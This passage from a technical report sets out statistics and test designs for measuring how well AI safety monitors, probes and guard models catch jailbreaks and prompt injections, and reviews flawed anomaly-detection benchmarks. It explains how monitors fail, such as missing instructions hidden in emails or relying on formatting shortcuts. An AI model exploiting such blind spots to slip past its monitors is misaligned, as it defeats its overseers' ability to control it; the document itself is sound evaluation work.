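A pass is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with recall just under 99%, and releases any version that passes the 299-case test. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be about 64%. Results from the same test cases are not independent, so the actual chance may be lower, but the developer should still test any version that passes on fresh cases.

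### Why near-duplicates count for less

All these formulas assume that each test case is drawn independently from the traffic the claim covers. Test sets often break this assumption, for example when a developer turns 30 jailbreaks into 300 by asking a language model to paraphrase each one ten times.

Errors can cluster strongly among similar cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took maths word problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. A tester who happened to leave out 2/7 could run thousands of versions and miss most of these errors. Two other models each had a problem on which a single value accounted for most of the errors (86% and 81%). These are arithmetic errors, but a monitor that misses one jailbreak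 is also likely to miss paraphrases of it.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.8, 300 cases in groups of ten are equivalent to about 37 independent cases. If the monitor catches every case, the test then supports a claim of at least about 92% recall, compared with 99% for 300 independent cases.

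When a monitor makes no errors, ρ can't be estimated because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the 30 original jailbreaks, which supports recall of about 90%. The same applies to safe conversations, because 30,000 of them from 300 customers may contain only a few hundred distinct patterns of use.

### New kinds of failure

Vendors often want to claim that a monitor will catch kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. The sample size for this claim is the number of kinds of failure tested. A thousand examples of one kind show how well the monitor handles that kind, but they count as only one observation of how it handles new kinds.

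If a monitor catches all seven kinds tested, meaning it reaches some stated recall on each, the zero-error formula gives 0.05^(1/7), or about 0.65. The tester can then claim with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 65% of kinds, however many test cases there are of each kind. To support a claim of 90%, the monitor would need to catch all of 29 kinds, and for 99%, all of 299.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a more generous figure for a similar problem. They ask how far to trust a method of building software that has always worked before. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n trials should put the chance of another success at

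(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a monitor catches seven out of seven kinds, the best estimate of its chance of catching the next kind is 8/9, or 89%, which leaves a one in nine chance of missing it. The 65% figure is a cautious lower limit on the share of all kinds the monitor would catch.

Both figures are valid only if the seven kinds are a random sample of all the kinds that matter. Nobody can draw such a sample, because there is no complete list to draw from. Researchers choose kinds they have thought of and can produce examples of, as Feng and colleagues did for the seven failure types in their MOOD benchmark. Kinds nobody has thought of may well be harder to detect, in which case even 65% is too high.

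The count also depends on how failures are divided into kinds. A vendor could call role-play jailbreaks one kind, or split them by character and report twenty. Williams and colleagues handled this by registering their rules for recognising a new kind before they looked at the results. They then calculated how common a new kind would have to be for their search to find it, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search would find any kind occurring at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the limit was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. At 10 million replies a day, a kind of failure just below that limit could occur about 280 times a day.

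### The limits of testing for very rare failures

For some harms even one miss in 100,000 attempts is too many. Engineers of aircraft and railway software have faced such targets for decades. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long test without failures could show about such a system. If an assessor starts with no opinion and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

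t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for any period without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies roughly to a monitor, with attacks in place of hours. If a monitor has caught 299 attacks without a miss, there is about an even chance that it will miss at least one of the next 300. This is consistent with the earlier claim of 99% recall, because a monitor with exactly 99% recall would miss three attacks in 300 on average.

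An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median of a million hours before failure but will test for only a thousand. That person must in effect believe in the million hours before the test begins. They considered where such a belief might come from and found each source weak:

- A good record with earlier products helps only if the new one is similar enough, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.
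- Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so one cannot multiply their failure rates. Two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks will probably miss more than 0.01% together.
- Repairs can introduce new faults. Only another long run without failures can restore confidence, and retraining a monitor on the cases it missed raises the same problem.

One recommendation was to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow designers to claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety software, so they had to add separate protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly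 demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer samples

Recent work on language models tries to get more information from each test case, because simply counting failures works poorly for rare behaviours. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always show none of it. Measuring a rare rate also takes more cases than showing that it is below a given limit. About 300,000 cases without a failure support a rate below 1 in 100,000, but Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of about 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes 10 million.

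Kim and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of model runs needed. The tester draws more cases from regions where failures are common, then gives each failure there a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling. The weight is P/Q, where P is the probability of the case in real traffic and Q is its probability in the skewed sample. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs 156-fold. But the method adjusts the sampling based on failures already found, so if the early samples contain none, the sampling doesn't change. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study.

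Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, even if it has not yet produced one, and fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts on a suitable scale. From 900 prompts they forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. A similar method might predict a monitor's false alarms, since safe conversations that score just under the threshold give some indication of how often others will cross it. However, the researchers forecast for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, and they assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test.

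A third approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method keeps the prompts with the worst results, generates new ones that do at least as badly, and repeats this until it reaches the target. If four rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 20% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. In some cases 200 model runs were enough. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

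Such estimates are also hard to check, because the true rates are too low to measure by counting events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and finds that one existing approach tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

These methods could reduce the effort needed to measure a monitor's rare misses on attacks from a source the tester can already sample, but they do not increase the number of kinds of attack tested. Williams and colleagues raise the same concern about skewed sampling from old conversations. If a new model gains an ability that never comes up in those conversations, even a corrected sample may not reveal the failures that come with it.

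## Building a test set that the monitor has not in effect already seen

The sample-size formulas assume that test cases come from the traffic the claim covers, but most published tests draw them from the same datasets as the training data. A monitor may then score well by recognising the source rather than the harm, and adding more cases from that source won't reveal this.

A monitor's training data can overlap with a test case in two ways. It may include the same text or a close copy, which is called contamination. Or it may include other texts from the same collection, with the same layout, length and phrasing. Test designs differ in how much of this overlap they remove.

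| Test design | What is new to the monitor | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual cases | Whether the monitor relies on habits of each source |
| Official test split | The cases, and sometimes the method of collecting or labelling them | The same, if the maintainers simply cut their data in two |
| Held-out dataset | A source | Whether a similar dataset in the training data helped |
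| Held-out category | A kind of harm or attack, as the tester defines it | Performance on kinds missing from the whole collection |
| Newly written cases | The texts, and often their style | Performance on attacks that the writer did not think of |
| Blind shared task | Cases that someone else chose, with hidden labels | Performance on traffic unlike the organisers' data |

The designs run roughly from mild to severe, though a particular official split can be harder than a particular held-out dataset.

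### Random and official splits

In a random split, the developer shuffles all the labelled cases, trains on perhaps 80% of them and tests on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part left out each time, until every case has been in the test set once. A good score shows that the monitor has done more than memorise individual texts, provided the developer keeps near-duplicates together. If the data include ten paraphrases of one jailbreak, all ten must go on the same side of the split.

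Many datasets come with an official test split. This is still a random split if the maintainers made it by shuffling one collection and dividing it in two. The test can be much harder if they collected or labelled the test cases separately.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 official test prompts. A linear probe on the model Gemma-3-27B reached an F1 of 0.978 on a random fifth of the training data, but 0.880 on the official test. On three other models, F1 fell by 0.10 to 0.12. Some of the fall may reflect a different share of harmful prompts in the official test, since F1 depends on that share.

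In one case, the random split also gave the higher score to the wrong design. On Qwen3-30B, a more flexible probe scored higher than the linear one on the random split (0.971 vs 0.958) but slightly lower on the official test (0.849 vs 0.855).

### How formatting can stand in for harm

Suppose a developer has one dataset of 1,000 attacks typed into a chat window and another of 1,000 harmless business emails, each starting with "Subject:". The rule "flag anything without a subject line" is right on all 2,000 texts, so it gets every test case right in a random split. The same would be true with 2 million such texts.

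Now an operator connects this monitor to an agent that reads the company's email and answers questions from staff. Attackers hide their instructions in emails, which have subject lines, so the monitor misses every attack. It also flags every question from staff, because those have no subject lines. If the traffic consists only of these two kinds of text, AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

The shortcut worked because all the examples in each dataset had the same label, so anything that identified the dataset also revealed the label. If the developer kept a third dataset, of emails with hidden attacks, out of training and tested the monitor on it, recall would be zero, which would expose the problem.

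### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The leave-one-dataset-out test does this systematically. With K datasets, the developer trains K monitors, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each monitor on the one left out of its training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the test to probes that detect malicious prompts. Its 18 datasets hold about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They cover direct requests for harm, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read. Fomin merged two near-identical password datasets for this test, which left 17 to hold out.

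A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits of the six datasets that have them. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models and reports gaps ranging from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models had an AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores could not be used to predict which would lose most.

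The average hides large differences between datasets. For the six with official splits, the accuracy of the Llama probe was as follows.

| Dataset | Official test split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
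| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official split has only 116 cases, so small differences mean little. The monitor's false positive rate on Enron, a collection of ordinary company emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator who trusted the first figure would have had more than twenty times as many false alarms as expected.

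Results also depended on the model being monitored. Held-out recall on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the results of tool calls, was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. A held-out test on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same design will perform on another.

Several features of the study affect how to read the 0.912:

- Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so they have no AUROC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and if some of them score everything higher than others do, pooling lowers AUROC even where each probe ranks its own cases well. Ranking did fail on some datasets, though. AUROC within the mixed datasets ran from 0.655 to 0.994.
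- Single-class datasets make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. On five mixed datasets, leaving out one that is 95% malicious, average accuracy still fell by 12.5 points.
- About 10.5% of the data were exact duplicates of text in another dataset, all of them benign. Some "unseen" cases were thus in the training data after all.
- For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer with the best held-out accuracy. This lets the held-out data influence the design and makes the results slightly too good. A stricter test would choose the layer using only the training datasets.

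Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor. This affiliation matters most for the paper's comparison with other companies' guards, which the probe outperforms on several types of attack. It matters less for the gap, which reflects badly on the paper's own probes and which others can check because Fomin used public datasets and released the code.

Only someone who can retrain the monitor can run this test. A customer who buys a finished guard has to ask the developer for held-out results or collect cases that the developer cannot have used. Even when a public dataset is left out of a probe's training data, the underlying language model may have been trained on it.

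### Leaving out a whole category

When a tester leaves one dataset out of training, a similar one may remain. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both collections of harmful requests, and their activations lie close together. When Fomin removed the whole category from training, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had helped the probe classify the other.

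Accuracy changed much less on the other attack categories. It fell by about one point each on jailbreaks and indirect injections, and rose by 9.9 points on one dataset of emails with injected instructions once the related datasets were removed. Pooled AUROC over the whole benchmark fell by another 2.8 points. Holding out a category is usually a harder test than holding out a dataset, but the result depends on how the tester defines the categories. AdvBench and HarmBench share a category, but held-out recall was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, so an average for "harmful requests" would not describe performance on either dataset.

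Of these retraining tests, holding out a category comes closest to testing whether a monitor would catch a new kind of failure. The same design can test a lie detector on a kind of lie it was not trained on, and some researchers restrict the training data to create such gaps. But Fomin had only three attack categories to hold out. By the zero-error formula for kinds of failure, even a perfect result on all three would only support the claim that the monitor catches at least 37% of kinds.

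### Finding the shortcuts

A simple first check is to train a classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. Fomin's classifier was correct for 89.1% of texts using the raw activations and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be correct 5.6% of the time. High accuracy shows that the monitor could use differences between datasets as a shortcut, but not that it does, because some differences, such as those between emails and chat questions, are legitimate.

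To look for features that the probe does rely on, Fomin compared its weights before and after removing each dataset. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out of training. A value near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight. A value near 0 means that the weight almost vanishes without one of them, and a negative value means that it changes sign.

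In the email example, suppose the developer now trains on all three datasets and the feature "has a subject line" gets a weight of −3, which counts as evidence of safety. Without the harmless business emails, the only texts with subject lines are attacks, and the weight becomes +0.3. Retention is 0.3/(−3), or −0.1. If the feature "tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions" has a weight of 2.0, and its lowest weight with any one dataset removed is 1.8, its retention is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9.

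Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have looked like good features in a simple comparison of those frequencies. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

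Low retention does not prove that the probe depends on a feature. If two features carry nearly the same information, training can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the verdicts. Fomin found that removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

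Fomin also tried seven standard remedies and measured the change in average held-out accuracy:

- Training the classifier so that an opponent could not tell which dataset a text came from added 0.4 points, but results varied widely between runs.
- Deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset cost 1.75 points.
- Giving small datasets more weight cost 1.0 or 0.5 points, depending on the formula.
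- Balancing the categories of attack cost 0.8 points.
- Balancing safe and unsafe cases made no difference.
- Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero added 0.7 points.

The failure of the deletion method is the most informative. Deleting the directions that identify datasets raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of injected emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry some information about harm. Fomin did not tune these remedies exhaustively, and they may work better elsewhere, but a vendor who says that one of them has solved the problem should show held-out results.

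### What probes learn in place of harmfulness

Retention can show which features are unstable, but testers can also find out what a monitor responds to by changing one property of the text and keeping the rest the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this with probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on at most 500 examples from each of two datasets, one malicious and one benign. In-distribution accuracy was above 98%, but recall on HarmBench, which the probes had not seen, was between 0% and 31%.

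These results are worse than Fomin's 42.8% on the same dataset. The probes differ in other ways, but one likely reason is that Fomin's had many training datasets and each of these had only two. Each of the two contained a single class, so almost any difference between them would separate the labels.

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words. On the same random splits, it classified 84% to 100% of cases correctly, and more than 95% in most combinations. This shows that the test could not distinguish an understanding of harm from a word count, though it doesn't prove that the probes count words too. Any tester can run the same baseline in a few minutes.

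They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified nearly all the originals correctly still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. The other 8% to 37% now passed, so the content had some influence, but for most prompts the form was enough to trigger a flag.

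GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench so that they stayed harmless but no longer followed the original dataset's phrasing. The probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The probes also wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

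Some of the substitutions were odd, as the bread example shows, and a probe might react unpredictably to odd text. But oddness alone would not explain why rewording brought the verdicts back to normal. On Gemma-3-4B, two other types of classifier gave much the same result. Reading a different layer did not help with unseen data either. Probes trained on other datasets had a recall of between 23% and 46% on AdvBench, whether they read the first, middle or last layer.

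When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly in 96.5% to 100% of cases from four of the datasets. The models may have seen these well-known public datasets in training, so the figures could overstate their ability to recognise unsafe prompts. Still, a probe can miss information that the model itself can use.

Testers can copy this design for any monitor, including a guard they cannot retrain. They write a harmless twin for each unsafe case, in the same form, so that every form appears with both labels. If the monitor classifies most twins the same way as the originals, it is responding to the form.

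### Newly written cases

Cases written after a monitor's release cannot have been in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's large drop may reflect contamination and that organisations expecting new attacks might be better off with a guard like Granite.

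These figures are accuracies, so they depend on the mix of benign and harmful prompts, which differs between the two sets. By Young's totals, about 38% of the public prompts are benign, but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%) are. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, an apparent loss of 31 points even though its behaviour had not changed. Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all benign and all harmful prompts, which is enough to estimate its recall on each set.

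| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 29% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

LlamaGuard's loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of cases, whereas Qwen3Guard's reflects a real collapse in recall. Granite's recall hardly changed, but it started at only about 50%, and the guard got about a third of the benign prompts wrong. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A small gap is no reason to choose a guard like this, because one that performs so poorly on familiar prompts has little room to get worse on new ones.

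Contamination is one possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop, but Young accepts that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style and difficulty, so any guard might find them harder, even one that had never seen the public set. Young acknowledges that the person who wrote the new prompts had ideas about which attacks would succeed. This lowers scores on the new prompts, while contamination raises scores on the public ones, so both widen the gap. With only 145 cases, the exact 95% interval around the new score of 33.8% is wide, at about 26% to 42%, but still far below 91%.

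A tester who wants to separate these explanations needs more than one new set:

- Reworded versions of the public prompts, at the same difficulty. If recall falls on these, the guard probably depended on the exact wording.
- New prompts that imitate the style and difficulty of the public ones. A fall here suggests that the guard had learnt the public cases and not the type.
- New prompts in a new style. If recall falls only here, contamination is an unlikely explanation, and the guard has trouble with the style or the difficulty.
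- Public prompts that first appeared after the guard's release, which the developer could not have used.

Each set needs benign prompts in the same style and proportion. The writers should finish before seeing any of the monitor's verdicts, because dropping the cases it catches would make any monitor look bad. Two people should label each case independently.

The test software can also distort the comparison. Young ran five of the guards with seven prompt templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but ShieldGemma-2B, a Google guard, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Testers should run each guard in the format its developer specifies and report how many of its answers they could not read as a verdict.

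### Blind shared tasks

In a shared task, the organisers publish training data, withhold the test labels and score all teams' entries, so entrants cannot choose easy test cases or adjust the labels. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry to one such competition, which partly involved judging whether an AI system's written reasoning in reply to a query was safe. A fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test. Flipping a coin would give about 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

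The training texts were all in one language and ran to between 8,000 and 12,000 characters, whereas the test texts came in more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters. Because language and length changed together, the result doesn't show which change caused the fall in performance. An operator whose traffic resembles the training data need not expect a similar fall, but nothing in the validation score indicated that this one would happen.

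In Condrey's published scores, validation identified the weakest approaches but not the better of the top two. The two approaches with the lowest validation scores also did worst on the test, at 0.362 and 0.350. A simple word-frequency model came second to XLM-RoBERTa in validation, with 0.793, but beat it on the test, with 0.500. Condrey describes the relation between validation and test scores as inverse, but this is too strong, because the model that scored best in validation did not score worst on the test.

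Condrey describes a check that needs no labels, from the related task of telling AI-written solutions from human ones. The tester compares the share of cases in which each feature is active in the training data and in the new data. One feature, the presence of a "Final Answer" heading, was active in 93.6% of training cases and in none of the test cases, so it could contribute nothing on the test set. An operator can run this check on a sample of live traffic before switching a monitor on. A feature that passes may still be useless. When Condrey replaced features like this heading with measures of vocabulary that were active in every text, validation F1 rose by 0.172 but test F1 rose by only 0.009.

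Condrey's final entry for the safety task combined several prompted language models with a search for refusal phrases. It scored 0.66 and came third of seven teams, while the winner scored 0.75. Condrey reports test scores for seven approaches, and the best of seven scores slightly overstates how well that approach works. A blind test loses some of its value every time a developer receives a score and tries again. A company can get much of the protection of a blind test by having someone outside the development team build the test set, keep the labels and return one score for each release.

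## Checking that an anomaly-detection benchmark is sound

All the tests described so far need labelled unsafe cases. Labelled anomalies are harder to find, because real anomalies are rare, differ from one another and include kinds nobody has seen yet. Benchmark makers therefore create anomalies or borrow them from data collected for another purpose, and either method can produce a test that a trivial rule passes. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from tables of measurements and from time series, which are successive readings of something such as a patient's pulse or the load on a server.

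### Where the anomalies come from

Records from a real application, such as a company's logs of computer use, make the most realistic test, but their owners often keep them private. Synthetic data let the tester set the difficulty exactly, but they are tidier than real data. Many researchers instead take a dataset made for classification and treat one of its classes as anomalous. For example, they might keep the ordinary messages and a handful of the spam from an email dataset. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) prefer this method in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. They require the anomalies to come from a different process than the normal data, so that they are not just the most extreme normal cases.

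However, the borrowed labels may not mean much. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) traces the origins of the 128 datasets in the UCR classification archive, a popular collection of time series, and concludes that 52 of them do not pose a real prediction problem. In 14 datasets, the label only identifies the source of the recording. A benchmark that treated one of those classes as anomalies would test whether a detector flags a new person or device.

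### Four flaws in popular benchmarks

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examines the most widely used time-series benchmarks, which come from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research project called OMNI. It argues that most of the individual series have at least one of four flaws.

The first is triviality. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of standard MATLAB code can solve it with basic operations such as means, maxima and differences. For Yahoo's 367 series they used variations on a rule that flags time t when

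|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u·M + c·S + b

where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps within a window of k points, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. This solved 316 of the series, or 86%. In 193 of them b was enough by itself, so the rule was just "flag any jump bigger than b".

Wu and Keogh searched for the values of k, c and b that solved each series, which an operator without labels cannot do. Their result shows that most of the anomalies stand out in a very simple statistic, but not that one fixed rule would find them all. Still, a 90% score on such data is not evidence that a complicated detector needs its complexity.

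Anomalies are also far too common in some series. In three of the NASA series, one continuous anomaly covers more than half of the test data, which makes the task closer to ordinary classification.

Wrong labels are harder to spot without plotting the data. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a large street protest. A detector that found only those seven would score zero, with seven false alarms. The anomaly that Numenta attributed to the city's marathon was caused by the clocks changing on the same day.

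Many recordings stop when the machine fails, so the anomaly comes at the end. In the Yahoo data, a rule that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

Together, these flaws make scores almost impossible to interpret. A perfect score would suggest a mistake or fraud because so many labels are wrong, and so many of the problems are trivial that an F1 of 0.9 would be unimpressive. Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four benchmarks.

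### How the replacements have fared

Wu and Keogh's replacement benchmark, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with one anomaly in each. Some of the anomalies are real and confirmed by independent evidence. For example, one series records a patient's pulse, and an ECG taken at the same time shows a single abnormal beat. In other series, Wu and Keogh inserted a plausible fault, such as one step by a limping left foot in a recording of the right foot. The detector outputs the most likely location of the anomaly in each series, and its score is the percentage of series it gets right. Random guesses would rarely be right, because the median anomaly takes up only 0.34% of its series, according to *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026).

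The archive fixes much of what was wrong, but at some cost:

- A detector that knows there is exactly one anomaly never has to decide that nothing is wrong, so accuracy on the archive says nothing about false alarms. Wu and Keogh accept that testers must measure these separately.
- Most of the anomalies are artificial, according to *Is it worth it?* (2022).
- Each series tracks a single quantity, a limit noted in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), whereas many real systems produce dozens of related signals.
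- Small differences in accuracy mean little. A detector that gets 125 of the 250 right has an exact 95% interval of about 44% to 56%.

Lyu also found one duplicate file, which is a minor fault by the standards of the older benchmarks.

*The Elephant in the Room*, by Liu and Paparrizos, presents TSB-AD, a larger collection of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), its curators removed series with labelling errors or too little context. But *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that four of the sources in TSB-AD, including Yahoo and Numenta, still have the old problems, and excludes them from its own tests. Benchmarks with many signals have similar problems. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) extends Wu and Keogh's criticisms to the other public datasets it covers. In one of them, a single easy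 anomaly accounts for about 65% of all anomalous time steps, so a detector that finds only that anomaly can still have a recall of about 65%.

### Point adjustment

A sound dataset can still give meaningless results if the scoring is too generous. Under point adjustment, a common protocol since 2018, a detector that flags any point in an anomalous stretch gets credit for every point in it. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough for an operator to react.

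Suppose a detector flags 5% of points at random. The chance that it flags at least one point in a stretch of 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so it "catches" nearly every such stretch without looking at the data. If a series has 10,000 points and ten anomalous stretches of 100 points each, the expected counts give these scores:

| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point by point | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
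| Point-adjusted | 69% | 99.4% | 0.81 |
| Composite | 10% | 99.4% | 0.18 |

Longer anomalies make this worse. When the only anomaly is 1,000 points long, a detector that flags 1% of points at random has a point-adjusted F1 of about 0.96. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed on real benchmarks that random scores could match or beat the best published detectors after point adjustment. Point adjustment also inflates the scores of real detectors. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with no change in what the detector flagged.

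The composite score in the last row counts recall by stretches but precision by points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it where one warning during an anomaly is enough. The random detector scores 0.18, the same as if it had flagged everything, so the composite score correctly shows no skill. Another remedy is to adjust a stretch only if the detector has flagged a minimum share of it, such as 20%. A detector that flags points at random at a 5% rate almost never reaches that share.

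Lyu tested the replacement scores on the UCR archive by using them to grade random numbers and other detectors without skill. The table shows how often these no-skill detectors scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors, depending on how many attempts the researcher made before reporting the best one.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
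| AUROC, point by point | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

When a series has a single anomaly, the AUROC of a random score varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can look excellent. The random score's area under the precision–recall curve stays close to the share of anomalous points, so picking the best attempt gains little. The six real detectors were fairly simple, and stronger ones would probably lower all these rates. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating the number of attempts. This would also help with real detectors, since researchers can pick the best of several runs.

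### How much the benchmark decides the result

Emmott and colleagues measured how far results depend on the way a benchmark is built. They took 19 public datasets of numerical measurements, relabelled them and produced 25,685 benchmarks, varying four properties:

- Difficulty is how easily a supervised classifier, which has seen the labels, confuses the anomalies with normal points.
- Frequency is the share of points that are anomalous, from 0.1% to 10%.
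- Clustering compares the spread of the anomalies with that of the normal points. Tightly packed anomalies can look like a normal group.
- Irrelevant features are extra columns of shuffled values, added until the average distance between points has grown by up to a factor of two.

Eight detection algorithms were run on every benchmark. On 41% of the benchmarks, none of the eight had an AUROC significantly better than that of a random ranking, using a test that a random ranking would pass once in 1,000 tries. This failure rate varied with each benchmark property.

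| Property | Easier setting | Failures | Harder setting | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Lowest | 28% | Highest | 75% |
| Frequency | 10% anomalous | 25% | 0.1% anomalous | 73% |
| Clustering | Scattered | 37% | Clustered | 44% |
| Irrelevant features | None added | 31% | Average distance doubled | 52% |

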